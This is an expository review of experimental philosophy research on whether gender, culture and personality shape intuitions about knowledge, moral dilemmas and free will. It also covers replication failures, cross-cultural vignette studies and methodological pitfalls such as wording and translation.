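Women were more inclined than men to say that a man named George knows he is not a brain in a vat, and to blame a shipwrecked sailor who pushes another off a plank to save himself. They were less inclined to say that "water" means the same on Earth and Twin Earth, or that the system in Searle's Chinese room understands Chinese.

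### How Buckwalter and Stich collected the evidence

The pair asked other researchers whether they knew of any data on gender differences in intuitions. Several who had recorded their participants' gender without analysing it then did the analysis. Buckwalter also reanalysed one of his earlier studies.

The paper repeatedly acknowledges that many cases showed no gap between women and men. But it doesn't report how many comparisons researchers made in total, as Adleberg, Thompson and Nahmias point out in *Do men and women have different philosophical intuitions?* (2014), so nobody can tell how many gaps to expect by chance.

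The new experiments raise the same worry. They involved 1,836 people, but the four cases in the paper account for only 384. Buckwalter and Stich excluded some of the others, such as those who had taken a philosophy course, but other participants had read cases that showed no gap. Adleberg and her colleagues estimated in a blog post, *Do Women Have Different Philosophical Intuitions than Men?*, that Buckwalter and Stich had probably run 15 to 20 experiments.

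Selection cannot easily explain every result. The gender gap Holtzman found on free will had a p-value below 0.0005, low enough to remain significant after a correction for 100 comparisons. The best way to find out which gaps were real was to repeat the experiments.

### Repeating the experiments

Adleberg and her colleagues gave nearly all the cases to students on a critical thinking course at Georgia State University. One group of 136 read seven stories and another group of 158 read seven more, which gave 23 comparisons between women and men. The team used a Šidák correction, which lowered the significance threshold for each comparison from 0.05 to about 0.002 to keep the chance of even one false positive across the whole set at about 5%. None of the differences between women and men was significant at this threshold.

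In *On Gender and Philosophical Intuition*, Seyedsayamdost (2013) independently repeated the four textbook cases and Holtzman's three. For each textbook case, he recruited 103 to 156 people on Mechanical Turk, the website for small paid tasks that Buckwalter and Stich had used, and another 80 to 100 through SurveyMonkey. For each of Holtzman's cases, he had 92 to 137 participants. None of these main comparisons showed a statistically significant difference between women and men.

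| Case | Original: women / men | Adleberg and colleagues: women / men | Seyedsayamdost: women / men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter knows there is a watch | 71% / 41% | 57% / 44% | Not tested |
| Free to choose murder | 63% / 35% | 36% / 35% | 45% / 35% |
| George knows he is not a brain in a vat | 6.7 / 5.6 | 5.2 / 4.2 | 5.9 / 5.3 |
| "Water" means the same | 4.5 / 5.6 | 5.3 / 5.0 | 5.5 / 5.2 |
| The system understands Chinese | 3.3 / 4.1 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 3.3 / 3.3 |
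| The sailor is blameworthy | 5.6 / 5.0 | 4.9 / 4.9 | 5.5 / 5.2 |

The last four rows show averages on a scale from 1 to 7, and Seyedsayamdost's figures come from Mechanical Turk. On "water", the table shows small differences in the opposite direction to the original gap in both replications. But Seyedsayamdost's SurveyMonkey sample leaned the same way as the original, with women averaging 5.2 and men 5.9.

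Seyedsayamdost reported about thirty comparisons, many of them overlapping, and two showed a significant difference between women and men (p < 0.05). He made no formal correction for multiple comparisons, and we would expect one or two significant results by chance among that many. One was for the car story from the 2001 study of culture and knowledge, when he gave it to students in classrooms, but neither of his two online samples showed a significant gap on that story. The other was for the brain in a vat, after he left out people who had seen the case before.

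Friedman told Seyedsayamdost that he and Starmans, who first found the watch result, had also been unable to repeat it, and that their original sample may have been unusual.

A strict correction makes real differences easier to miss. Adleberg and her colleagues calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if gender accounted for at least 9% of the variation in answers. On a yes-or-no question, that is a gap of roughly 30 percentage points, about as large as the ones they were looking for. Their failure to find significant gaps is therefore less informative than the sizes of the gaps they measured. On free will, women and men were one point apart, with a margin of error of about 17 points, which is hard to reconcile with the original gap of 28. On the question about the watch, they were 13 points apart with a similar margin, so a moderate difference remains possible.

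The brain-in-a-vat case is the best candidate for a real gap. At Georgia State, women were again more inclined to say that George knows, though the difference just missed the corrected threshold for significance (p = 0.003). Women were also more inclined to say so in Seyedsayamdost's Mechanical Turk sample, but slightly less inclined in his SurveyMonkey sample. An average of the three samples, weighted by precision, puts women about half a point higher on the seven-point scale (p ≈ 0.01).

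Other evidence on knowledge points in the same direction. Adleberg and her colleagues cite John Turri's analysis of more than 30 experiments with 4,967 participants, in which 67% of women and 63% of men attributed knowledge. They also note that in Nagel's Canadian survey, women tended to attribute knowledge more often than men did when a story raised a doubt. Women may be slightly less moved by sceptical doubts than men are, but a four-point gap would not change the majority verdict on most cases.

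Adleberg and her colleagues then searched the wider literature, including more than 200 papers listed on a website for experimental philosophy. Very few reported testing for gender differences. Most of those that did found none, and the exceptions mainly concerned moral judgment.

### Who is readier to cause harm?

Some studies of moral dilemmas are much larger. *Gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas* (Friesdorf, Conway and Gawronski, 2015) reanalysed 40 studies with 6,100 participants to find out why men approve more often than women of harming one person to save several.

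Levesque (2015), in *Meta-analysis provides new insights on gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas*, quotes an example from Friesdorf in which you are hiding with other townsfolk from murderous soldiers when a baby starts to cry. Smothering the baby would keep the soldiers from finding and killing everyone. Someone who refuses to do it may be strongly averse to causing harm, or may care little about how many people survive, and we cannot tell which from the answer alone.

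Friesdorf and her colleagues used process dissociation to separate the two motives. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* explains that psychologists first developed this method in memory research. It compares situations where two motives favour different answers with ones where they favour the same answer. In the story above, aversion to harm counts against smothering the baby, while concern for outcomes counts in favour. In a matching story, discovery might lead only to a spell of forced labour, so both motives count against smothering the baby.

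Researchers give people several dilemmas of each kind and calculate two scores. Concern for outcomes is the share of harms a person rejects when harm does more damage than good, minus the share they reject when it does more good than damage. If a person rejects both equally often, the consequences make no difference to them and the score is zero. The method assumes that concern for outcomes settles some answers and that aversion to harm can affect only the rest. Aversion to harm is therefore the share of beneficial harms a person rejects, divided by one minus the first score. Here are two invented people:

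| | Rejects damaging harms | Rejects beneficial harms | Concern for outcomes | Aversion to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 90% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Person B | 70% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

Both people accept 40% of the beneficial sacrifices, so they would get the same score on an ordinary trolley survey, even though Person A is more averse to harm and cares more about outcomes.

On the ordinary measure, Friesdorf and her colleagues found that men were more willing than women to approve of beneficial sacrifices, by 0.52 standard deviations. At that difference, a randomly chosen man would be more willing than a randomly chosen woman about 64% of the time. Women scored 0.57 standard deviations higher on aversion to harm, while men scored only 0.10 higher on concern for outcomes. So women rejected more sacrifices mainly because they were more averse to causing harm, since they cared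 only slightly less about the number of lives saved.

Friesdorf and her colleagues attribute the gap to women's stronger emotional reactions to harm. That is plausible, but the scores are based on people's choices and do not measure emotion directly. People who are reluctant to act can also appear averse to harm, because the harmful option in these dilemmas usually requires acting.

*Beyond Trolleyology* reviews research with a newer method that separates reluctance to act from sensitivity to moral rules such as the one against killing. In two American studies, women scored higher than men on both. Women also scored higher on sensitivity to rules in a Chinese and a Japanese sample, but they scored higher on reluctance to act only in the Chinese one. Results for sensitivity to consequences were inconsistent. Reluctance to act may therefore explain part of the gap that Friesdorf and her colleagues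 found, but probably not all of it.

### How large is the moral difference?

The gap is much smaller when researchers ask about a single case. In *Men, women…who cares?*, a study of about 10,800 people, men were more likely than women to flip the switch and push the man off the footbridge. But the association with gender was only 0.05 for the switch and 0.06 for the footbridge, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the sample had roughly equal numbers of men and women, that is a difference of four or five percentage points.

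The two findings can be reconciled. A single yes-or-no answer is a crude measure of a person's general tendency, and averaging over many dilemmas removes much of the noise, so the same underlying difference appears larger. But the smaller figure is more relevant to philosophers' arguments, which usually rely on verdicts about single cases.

The difference also seems concentrated in dilemmas about causing harm. In 2010 Marc Hauser and two colleagues analysed volunteers' judgments of 145 varied scenarios on the Moral Sense Test, a Harvard website. Gender sometimes had a statistically significant effect, but it was consistently extremely small.

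Women and men also share the patterns of judgment that matter most for the trolley problem. In *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, Russian women, Russian men, Western women and Western men all tended to judge harm less permissible when it was caused by action rather than omission, as a means rather than a side effect, or with physical contact rather than without it. In one pair of stories, Russian men rated the omission 0.92 points more permissible than the action, and Russian women 1.02 points.

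Questionnaires about values show somewhat larger differences. *Sex differences in moral judgements across 67 countries* (Atari, Lai and Dehghani, 2020) found that women were consistently more concerned than men about care, fairness and purity. *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates, 2026) found that the gap on care had an effect size of 0.45 among 348,660 visitors to a research website, most of them American, but only 0.27 in an international sample of 11,969. The gaps on fairness and purity were 0.20 or less in both samples.

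Atari and his colleagues also found larger differences between women and men in individualist and gender-equal societies. If unequal treatment were the main source of these differences, we would expect them to be smaller in gender-equal societies. But gender-equal countries also tend to be rich and highly educated, so a correlation across countries cannot show that equality itself widens the gap.

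Some of these differences depend on which questions are asked. Zakharin and Bates gave a newer questionnaire to about 2,500 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Women again scored higher on care, but there was no gap on purity. Zakharin and Bates suggest that the older purity questions reflected women's greater sensitivity to disgust, because some of those questions mention disgust and the new ones do not.

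### Do intuitions drive women out of philosophy?

Women leave philosophy early. Buckwalter and Stich obtained enrolment figures from Rutgers University, where women made up 46% of students in introductory philosophy courses but 29% in the most advanced undergraduate ones. At the University of Minnesota, women's share fell from about 45% in introductory courses to 28% at the next level, and none of 11 other departments there showed the same pattern.

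Buckwalter and Stich suggest that more women than men may leave philosophy because women's intuitions more often conflict with their instructors'. A student might think that Peter knows there is a watch on the table, while her instructor treats the opposite verdict as obvious. The instructor has no argument for that verdict, because it is the starting point of the argument against the traditional definition of knowledge. The student may decide that she is no good at philosophy and choose another subject. Buckwalter and Stich present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that other explanations fit the Rutgers figures just as well.

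The hypothesis lost most of its support when the gaps failed to replicate. Adleberg and her colleagues add that it would be doubtful even if the gaps were real. In the plank case, women and men both blamed the sailor, but to different degrees. Philosophers disagree about free will, so few instructors would tell a student her answer is plainly wrong. In the Twin Earth case, women's answers were closer than men's to the standard view that "water" means different things on the two planets.

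Buckwalter and Stich had anticipated that last point. They replied that nobody knows which verdicts instructors of introductory courses favour. They also cited research by the psychologist Carol Dweck suggesting that girls and women are more likely than boys and men to see ability as fixed, and so to give up when something confuses them. Disagreeing with the instructor might then discourage women more, even if both sexes disagreed equally often. But this version of the argument no longer requires women's and men's intuitions to differ.

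Adleberg and her colleagues tested a related idea by surveying more than 700 introductory philosophy students at Georgia State. Women were less likely than men to say that their opinions differed from their classmates', and students who said theirs differed were more likely to plan on taking another course. Both findings count against this idea. But they come from one university and concern disagreement with classmates, whereas Buckwalter and Stich were mainly worried about disagreement with instructors. The women were also less likely than the men to think that philosophy was relevant to their lives or would help them get a job.

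## Do culture and personality shape judgments about free will and blame?

Holtzman asked about free will in a universe where earlier events fix everything that happens, and the gap between women's and men's answers disappeared in later studies. Other researchers have put similar questions to thousands of people around the world. Their answers do seem to depend on where they live and, to a small extent, on their personality.

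Philosophers call the idea behind these questions determinism. If it is true, the state of the world before your birth, together with the laws of nature, leaves only one thing you can have for lunch today. Compatibilists think that people could still act freely and deserve blame in such a world, and incompatibilists think they could not.

Determinism seems to rule out two things that freedom might require. One is alternate possibilities, the ability to do something other than what you actually do. The other is ultimate sourcehood, which means the chain of causes behind your action starts with you. In a deterministic world, you may choose a salad because you want one, but the causes of that desire go back to before you existed.

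The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that freedom does not require alternate possibilities. Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues (2019), in *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?*, illustrate his point with someone who decides to spend Sunday at home without knowing that the front door has jammed. This person could not have gone out, yet seems to have stayed in freely. The decision still started with them, whereas in a deterministic world it would not have. If people excuse a wrongdoer in a deterministic world but not one who merely had no alternative, they probably care about sourcehood, meaning whether the decision started with the wrongdoer.

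### Fries and murder in Universe A

Early evidence suggested that ordinary people are compatibilists. In 2005 Eddy Nahmias and three colleagues described a supercomputer that can calculate future events from all the laws of nature and the current state of the whole world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it calculates that he will rob a bank at 6 p.m. on a certain day in 2195, and he does. Of the people who read this, 83% considered him blameworthy.

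Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, suspected that people were reacting to the crime. They described two universes to undergraduates at the University of Utah. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything, including John's decision to have French fries. In Universe B, earlier events completely cause everything except human decisions. Mary also chooses fries there, but she could have chosen something else even if everything before her decision had been the same. Over 90% of the students thought our universe was more like B.

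Nichols and Knobe then asked some of the students whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. Other students read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of these students, 72% said that Bill was fully responsible.

The two answers can't both be right, because if Bill is fully responsible, then somebody in Universe A can be. Each student answered only one of the questions, chosen at random, so the two groups should have held similar opinions. If they did, at least 58% of the students would have given both answers. The length of Bill's story doesn't explain the contradiction either. In a one-sentence version, in which he stabs his family to death, half the students still said he could be fully responsible.

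Nichols and Knobe proposed that most people hold an incompatibilist theory, but that a vivid crime provokes an emotional reaction that overrides it. *Diversity and Disagreement* (Feltz and Cokely, 2024), a book about personality and philosophical judgment, describes a further test in which 64% said that a rapist in Universe A could be fully responsible, compared with 23% for a man who cheats on his taxes. But a later analysis of many such experiments found that emotion accounts for only about 1% of the variation in answers, far too little to explain the gap. According to Feltz and Cokely, Knobe no longer thinks that emotion makes people more compatibilist.

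Nahmias and two colleagues had a different explanation. They suspected that people who read an abstract description of determinism imagine that it bypasses the mind, so that John would end up with fries whatever he wanted. To test this, they told some participants that chemical reactions and neural processes completely cause our decisions, and told others that thoughts, desires and plans do. Both descriptions were deterministic, but 40% of participants judged the person free and responsible after reading the neural one, compared with 85% after reading the psychological one.

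### One abstract question in four countries

All of these participants were in the United States. In *Is Belief in Free Will a Cultural Universal?*, Sarkissian, Chatterjee and colleagues (2010) had some reason to expect different answers elsewhere. Psychologists had argued that Westerners tend to see a person as a separate being who acts on the world, while people in many other cultures see behaviour as depending largely on relationships with others. People with the second view might be less inclined to believe in a will that nothing else controls.

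The team gave the descriptions of Universes A and B to 231 students in four countries, followed by the abstract question about responsibility.

| Sample | Students | Our universe is more like B | Nobody in Universe A could be fully responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66 | 82% | 75% |
| India | 55 | 85% | 72% |
| Colombia | 70 | 77% | 68% |
| Hong Kong | 40 | 65% | 63% |

Most participants in every country gave the same two answers, and the differences between countries were not significant. Sarkissian and his colleagues called this agreement striking, particularly because most professional philosophers are compatibilists.

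The samples were too small to show that the four groups agree closely. With 40 students in Hong Kong, the true share of incompatibilists there could plausibly be anywhere from just under half to about three quarters. The 12-point gap between the United States and Hong Kong has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the true gap could be zero or as large as 30 points. The students in India and Hong Kong also attended English-speaking universities and answered in English, which might have made them more like the Americans than other people in India and Hong Kong are. Sarkissian and colleagues reply that psychologists often find cultural differences even between university students, so finding none is still informative.

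### Two murderers in twenty countries

Hannikainen and his colleagues surveyed 5,268 people in 20 countries and 16 languages. Each participant read one of two stories about a murder.

One story again features Bill, who lives in a universe where earlier events cause everything that happens. This time he kills his wife and children with a bomb. The other story takes place in the year 3072. Scientists have secretly put a chip in Martin's brain, and they monitor his thoughts as he considers killing his friend Adam, who is having an affair with Martin's wife. If Martin decides against it, they will use the chip to change his mind. He decides to kill Adam, so they do not intervene.

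Neither man could have avoided becoming a murderer. But Martin, like the person behind the jammed door, made the decision himself, while the causes of Bill's decision go back to the beginning of his universe.

| Judgment | Bill (determined universe) | Martin (unused chip) |
|---|---|---|
| Acted freely | 47% | 82% |
| Control, from 1 to 7 | 3.31 | 5.00 |
| Blame, from 1 to 7 | 4.67 | 5.90 |
| Punishment, from 1 to 7 | 5.04 | 5.99 |

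On average, participants agreed with Frankfurt about Martin. Their answers about Bill are harder to classify. Slightly more than half denied that he acted freely, yet the average ratings for blame and punishment were above the midpoint of the scale. The correlation between the answers about freedom and blame (0.46) implies that those who denied his freedom gave him an average blame rating of about 3.6, on a scale where 1 meant "not at all". Many of them evidently thought that someone can deserve some blame for an act that was not free. Researchers will therefore find more compatibilists if they ask about blame than if they ask about freedom.

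In the Americas, Europe and the Middle East, people judged Martin freer than Bill, more in control, and more deserving of blame and punishment. In mainland China, Hong Kong, India and Indonesia, they assigned the two men about the same blame and punishment. The Asian samples varied. South Korean participants, for example, saw no significant difference in control, but the team does not list South Korea among the places where blame and punishment were the same.

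The gap between the two men was smaller in much of Asia for two separate reasons, which appear when Asian participants' blame ratings are compared with those from each of the other regions. The smaller gap does not necessarily mean that sourcehood matters little to people there.

| Asian participants compared with | Blame for Martin | Blame for Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Europeans | 0.31 lower | 0.81 higher |
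| Middle Easterners | 0.72 lower | 1.00 higher |
| Americans (North and South) | 0.90 lower | 0.34 higher (not significant) |

Hannikainen and his colleagues attribute the results to differences in how people explain behaviour. In earlier research on a medicine mix-up at a children's hospital, many participants blamed a careless worker, whereas Chinese participants tended to blame the hospital for failing to check its medicines. People who look to circumstances may see both murderers as acting under outside pressure. This fits the lower ratings for Martin, who has scientists waiting to interfere with his brain. It fits the ratings for Bill less well, because people who look to circumstances might be expected to excuse him more readily than Europeans do, but the Asian participants blamed him more. The team did not measure how participants explain behaviour, and acknowledges that another cultural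 difference, such as individualism, could be responsible.

The stories differ in the crime as well as in sourcehood. Bill murders his wife and three children, while Martin murders a friend who has betrayed him. People who judged mainly by how horrible the crime was would blame Bill more, which would shrink or reverse the usual gap. So the Asian participants may have given more weight to the crime, rather than less weight to sourcehood.

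The statistical evidence for differences between countries is stronger than the evidence for a difference between Asia and other regions. The team had decided to call a result significant only if its p-value was below 0.005, and "suggestive" if it was between 0.005 and 0.05. The gap between Bill and Martin varied between countries, with a p-value well below 0.005. But the test that combined all the measures and compared Asia with the other regions gave a p-value of 0.008, which is only suggestive.

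### Can both studies be right?

Sarkissian's team found that students in different cultures gave similar answers, while Hannikainen's team reported a "dramatic" cultural difference. These findings are compatible because Sarkissian's team asked whether anyone in Universe A could be *fully* responsible, while Hannikainen's team asked how much blame one murderer, Bill, deserved. Someone can rate Bill's blame at 5 out of 7 and still think that nobody in his universe is fully responsible.

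The regional difference appears mainly when people's answers about Bill are compared with their answers about Martin, and Sarkissian's students never read about anyone like Martin. On the questions about Bill's freedom and control, Hannikainen's team found no significant difference between Asia and any other region either. People in different regions were about equally doubtful that a person in a determined universe acts freely.

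They did differ over how much to blame Bill, and a larger version of Sarkissian's study might have found a difference too. But Nichols and Knobe's experiments suggest that a question about a murderer and a question about people in general measure different things, even within one American university. Neither international team asked both questions, so their results don't show whether the gap between abstract and concrete questions is equally large in every country.

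### Did people understand the question?

After Bill's story, Hannikainen and his colleagues asked whether earlier events had brought about the murder and whether it had to happen. Thirty-one percent of participants said no, contradicting the story, but only about one in eight failed the equivalent question about Martin. Most people are convinced that human decisions in the real world are not determined, and many seem unable to set this conviction aside when reading a story.

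The team left these people out of its main analysis. This is reasonable, since the answers of someone who thinks Bill's decision was undetermined can't show whether determinism excuses him. But random assignment had made the two sets of readers alike, and removing 31% of one set and 13% of the other may have made them different again. If the people who rejected determinism were also the most inclined to hold murderers responsible, for instance, removing them would make Bill's remaining readers look too lenient.

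The exclusions cannot have created the whole difference between the two stories. If all 736 people excluded from Bill's story had said he acted freely, the share who thought so would rise from 47% to about 63%. If all 362 people excluded from Martin's story had said he did not act freely, his share would fall from 82% to about 72%, which is still higher than Bill's. When the team put everyone back in, the difference between the stories remained significant, and the team says its key finding did not change.

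A person can pass a check like this and still misunderstand determinism. In one of two experiments by Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis (*Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*), only 6% of participants failed a simple question about whether earlier events cause everything in Universe A. The team then looked for three deeper mistakes.

Some participants thought John would have chosen fries no matter what he wanted or believed. This is the bypassing that Nahmias had suspected, and it is a mistake because in a deterministic world people's wants are among the causes of what they do. Some were fatalists, who thought John had to eat fries even if the past had been different. Others thought there was a slight chance he could have chosen something else even if the past had been exactly the same, which determinism rules out. Researchers call this mistake intrusion, because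 people's ordinary belief in open choices intrudes on the story.

The difference between determinism and fatalism is easier to see in symbols. Let P₀ be the state of the world at some past time, L the laws of nature, P the present, and □ "it is necessary that". Determinism is the claim

□[(P₀ & L) → P]

which makes only the link necessary: given this past and these laws, this present must follow. A different past could have led to a different present. People make the fatalist mistake when they treat this as if it were

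(□P₀ & □L) → □P

where the past and the laws are themselves necessary, and so the present is too.

Across the two experiments, 81% of the 585 participants made at least one of these mistakes. Someone who mistakenly thinks that John's wishes make no difference will probably deny that he is responsible, and so look like an incompatibilist, while someone who mistakenly thinks he had a real chance to choose otherwise will tend to hold him responsible, and so look like a compatibilist. In *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues (2020) re-examined two classic studies that seemed to show that most people are compatibilists, and concluded that intrusion undermines that evidence.

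The 81% figure may overstate the confusion, because some of the test statements are debatable. One was that it is "not up to John" whether he eats fries, which an incompatibilist who fully understands determinism could accept. Another was that John could have decided against fries even though earlier events completely caused his decision. Some compatibilists would accept this if it means he would have decided differently had he wanted something else.

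In *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, Knobe (2025) objects to treating such answers as errors. People say that in a deterministic universe a person's actions would not depend on her beliefs and values, but a computer's output would still depend on its data and code. They also think that someone in that universe could give in to a craving for ice cream but could not resist one. Knobe concludes that people hold an extreme view of what determinism would do to human beings, and that researchers who reword their stories until this view disappears will measure people's opinions less accurately.

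Samuel Murray, one of the researchers who reported the 81%, replied that participants also contradict themselves. A fair number agreed both that a person would perform an action no matter what and that there was a slight chance he would not. Murray concludes that people who have never studied philosophy have no concept of determinism for researchers to measure. Knobe thinks these people have conflicting intuitions, as philosophers do, but feel no need to spend decades resolving them. The two agreed that they couldn't tell from contradictory answers alone which of them is right.

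If Murray is right, the percentages in Sarkissian's four samples may be similar only because students in the four countries misunderstood the same description in the same way. In *Do People Understand Determinism?*, Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer use the term "tracking problem" for the difficulty of making sure that people's answers respond to determinism.

Translation is another difficulty. Berniūnas and colleagues reviewed research on belief in free will in 2021 and found that up to 91% of the participants were WEIRD. They argued that the term "free will" has no content common to all cultures, so free will is not a psychological universal (reported in Lam and Yeung's *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, 2025). This is a serious problem for surveys that ask people whether they believe in free will. It is less serious for Sarkissian's question about responsibility and Hannikainen's questions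 about acting freely, control, blame and punishment. Still, words such as "freely" and "blame" may not have exact equivalents in all 16 languages.

### Extraverts and introverts

People within one country also disagree about determinism, and most give consistent answers across stories. When Adam Feltz, Edward Cokely and a colleague gave the same people the stories about the rapist and the tax cheat, 67% gave the incompatibilist answer to both and only 8% gave mixed answers. Feltz and Cokely wondered whether personality might explain some of this steady disagreement.

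In a 2009 study, 58 people read a story in which earlier events completely cause John's decision to kill his wife so that he can marry his lover. Participants rated how much they agreed that the decision was up to John, that he acted of his own free will and that he was morally responsible. They also filled in a short personality questionnaire. More extraverted participants tended to agree more with each statement. On average, the least extraverted quarter were roughly neutral and the most extraverted quarter clearly agreed, but each quarter included only about 15 people.

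Ten years later Feltz and Cokely combined 25 studies, eight of them unpublished, with 2,811 participants in all. The average association between extraversion and compatibilist answers was 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.24), measured as Fisher's *z*, a rescaled correlation that at this size is almost the same as an ordinary one. Squaring it shows that extraversion accounts for about 3.5% of the variation in people's answers. If you picked two people at random, the more extraverted one would be the more compatibilist about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the two traits were unrelated.

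The association was 0.22 for stories about emotionally charged acts such as murder. For unemotional cases, including abstract questions about whether free will is compatible with determinism, it was 0.09, which explains less than 1% of the variation, and the confidence interval included zero. Feltz and Cokely suggest that extraverts, who care more about social harmony, are more willing to condemn someone who has violated it, whatever caused the person to do so.

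The link between extraversion and compatibilist answers also appears among speakers of other languages, though less clearly. In a German study, only warmth, one component of extraversion, predicted compatibilist answers. In two studies of Spanish speakers, the correlations were 0.28 and 0.30, but each study had only about 70 participants. One study also found the link among philosophers who knew the free will debate well.

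The link with extraversion can also disappear when the same story follows other stories. The philosopher Derk Pereboom argued for incompatibilism with a series of four cases. In the first, neuroscientists directly manipulate a man into deciding to kill. In the second they have programmed his genes, in the third his community has trained him, and in the last he is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Pereboom argued that no difference between the cases would justify excusing the manipulated man but not the ordinary one. Feltz found that people's average agreement that the killer was free and responsible rose from 3.88 out of 7 in the first case to 5.71 in the last. This does not refute Pereboom, since people may be drawing a distinction they can't justify. Among those who read only the last case, extraverts were more inclined to hold the killer responsible (a correlation of 0.48).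 Among those who had read the other three first, extraversion made no significant difference, but emotionally stable people were more inclined to hold him responsible.

Hannikainen's survey was much larger than any of these, with over 1,600 people who had passed the check on Bill's story, but it only partly confirmed the link. Extraversion correlated at 0.09 with saying that Bill acted freely and at 0.11 with how much control people thought he had. Each correlation accounts for about 1% of the variation. Extraversion did not significantly predict blame or punishment, which is some evidence against the idea that extraverts are quicker to condemn.

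A three-question test of cognitive reflection, the tendency to check a first impression, predicted these judgments better. One question asks how long 100 machines would need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The answer is 5 minutes, but many people say 100. People with higher scores were less inclined to say that Bill acted freely (−0.16) or had control (−0.17), and gave him slightly less blame (−0.12) and punishment (−0.10). They were not more lenient towards Martin. More reflective people were also readier to excuse Bill in the Asian samples, where participants distinguished less between the two men on average.

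Differences in reflection seem to explain only a small part of the link with extraversion. Hannikainen and his colleagues suggest that they explain most of it, because extraverts tend to score lower on the test. But among people who read about Bill, extraversion and reflection correlated at only −0.13. Multiplying that by −0.16, the link between reflection and judging Bill free, gives 0.02, so reflection could account for only about 0.02 of the 0.09 correlation between extraversion and judging Bill free. Extraversion still predicted judgments of freedom and control when the team took reflection into account. The links with extraversion and reflection both seem real, but they are too weak to tell you much about any one person.

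### Agreeing with both sides

In their 2024 book, Feltz and Cokely conclude that intuitions about free will are fairly stable across cultures and that lasting disagreement occurs mostly within cultures. Their evidence for stability comes largely from Sarkissian's abstract question and from studies in German and Spanish. Hannikainen's results for Bill and Martin are harder to reconcile with their conclusion.

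Lam and Yeung reviewed 36 psychological studies with 10,176 participants and found inconclusive evidence on whether people think free will is compatible with determinism. People generally described free will as the ability to choose what one wants without being forced, and seldom mentioned determinism. The review left out experimental philosophy and anything published after October 2020. Of the 33 studies whose participants they could trace to a country, 29 included people in the United States.

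One of the few direct comparisons in their review surveyed 900 people in the United States and 900 in Singapore. Similar shares believed in free will (82% of Americans and 85% of Singaporeans), but 59% of Singaporeans believed in determinism, compared with 31% of Americans. When given a compatibilist and an incompatibilist definition of free will, 86% of Americans and 92% of Singaporeans agreed with both.

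## How can a cross-cultural vignette study mislead?

Most Americans and Singaporeans accepted two rival definitions of free will at once, so questionnaire answers do not always show what people think. Comparing cultures makes this problem harder. A study's wording, participants or statistics can produce a false difference between groups or hide a real one.

### Answers and intuitions

Cullen (2009), in *Survey-Driven Romanticism*, accused experimental philosophers of treating survey answers as direct reports of intuitions. An answer also depends on how participants interpret the story and on what they think the researchers want to know. People normally assume that a questioner has chosen their words for a reason, so they look for hints in the wording.

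Cullen tested this with stories from the 2001 study of culture and knowledge, which asked whether a character "really knows" something or "only believes" it. When he asked simply whether the character knows it, the share who attributed knowledge rose from 29% to 42% in the car story. In the story of the man whose rewired brain makes him always right about the temperature, it rose from 28% to 57%, so the change in wording reversed the majority verdict.

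The answer format also affected the results. Given two options for the car story, 71% of participants chose "only believes". On a five-point scale, 32% chose the "only believes" end, another 10% leaned that way, and 36% chose the middle. If we split the middle group evenly, about 60% favoured "only believes", so comparing 71% with 32% exaggerates the change.

Wording can create a gap between groups only if it affects them differently. Cullen argues that it may, citing research suggesting that Chinese participants pay more attention than Westerners to the norms of conversation. But he did not compare cultures himself, and 93% of his online participants were North American. The cultural gap on the car story did not recur even with the original wording, so chance explains it better than wording does.

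Participants also add things to a story. When Cullen asked students in Melbourne to explain their answers, many who had chosen "only believes" gave reasons like "nobody can ever truly KNOW anything". Someone who thinks this will agree with most philosophers about a Gettier case, but for a reason unrelated to luck. Two cultures could therefore give identical percentages even if people in one are responding to luck and people in the other doubt that anyone can know anything. Other participants reject part of the story, as many did when they read about a universe where earlier events fix every decision.

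Researchers can guard against this by asking people for their reasons and by including a matched ordinary case, since anyone who thinks nobody knows anything will deny knowledge there too. Comprehension questions also help, but excluding people who fail them can distort a comparison, as it may have done with Bill and Martin, so careful researchers report results both with and without those people.

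Experimental philosophers have mostly responded to such criticism with more experiments. They change the materials, methods or population to see whether a result survives, which Sytsma and colleagues call "turning the dials". Teams did this with the ambiguous question about whom John is "talking about" in the Gödel case. Cullen's criticism also applies to the older method, because a lecturer who tries out a case on a class has to choose some wording too.

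### Words without an exact equivalent

The nearest translation of a word like "know", "wrong" or "intentionally" may cover different things. The usual Chinese translation of "immoral" is *bu daode*. In *Immorality East and West*, Buchtel, Guan and colleagues found that Chinese participants tended to apply the word to uncivilised behaviour, whereas Westerners linked immorality more closely to harm. So if Chinese participants call spitting in the street *bu daode* and Americans don't call it immoral, the two groups may still agree completely that it is uncouth and does little harm.

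Translating "intentionally" carries a similar risk. In Knobe's story, the chairman knows about the side effect both in the version where it harms the environment and in the one where it helps. If a translator picked a word closer to "knowingly", participants could reasonably say yes to either version, and the Knobe effect would seem to be missing from that culture.

Researchers disagree about whether Japanese has an exact equivalent of "know". It has two verbs for knowing a fact, *shiru* and *wakaru*, and the philosopher Masaharu Mizumoto has claimed that neither quite matches "know". In *Shiru, wakaru and Japanese ethno-epistemology*, Farese argues from a large collection of Japanese texts and contemporary literature that *shiru* is an exact match. If Mizumoto is right, researchers running a Gettier study in Japan have no single correct way to word the question.

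The evidence of a mismatch is stronger for knowing *how* to do something. Mizumoto's *Knowledge-How, Ability, and Linguistic Variance* reports large differences between answers to the English and Japanese questions. His results suggest that being able to do something is neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing how to do it, in the Japanese sense.

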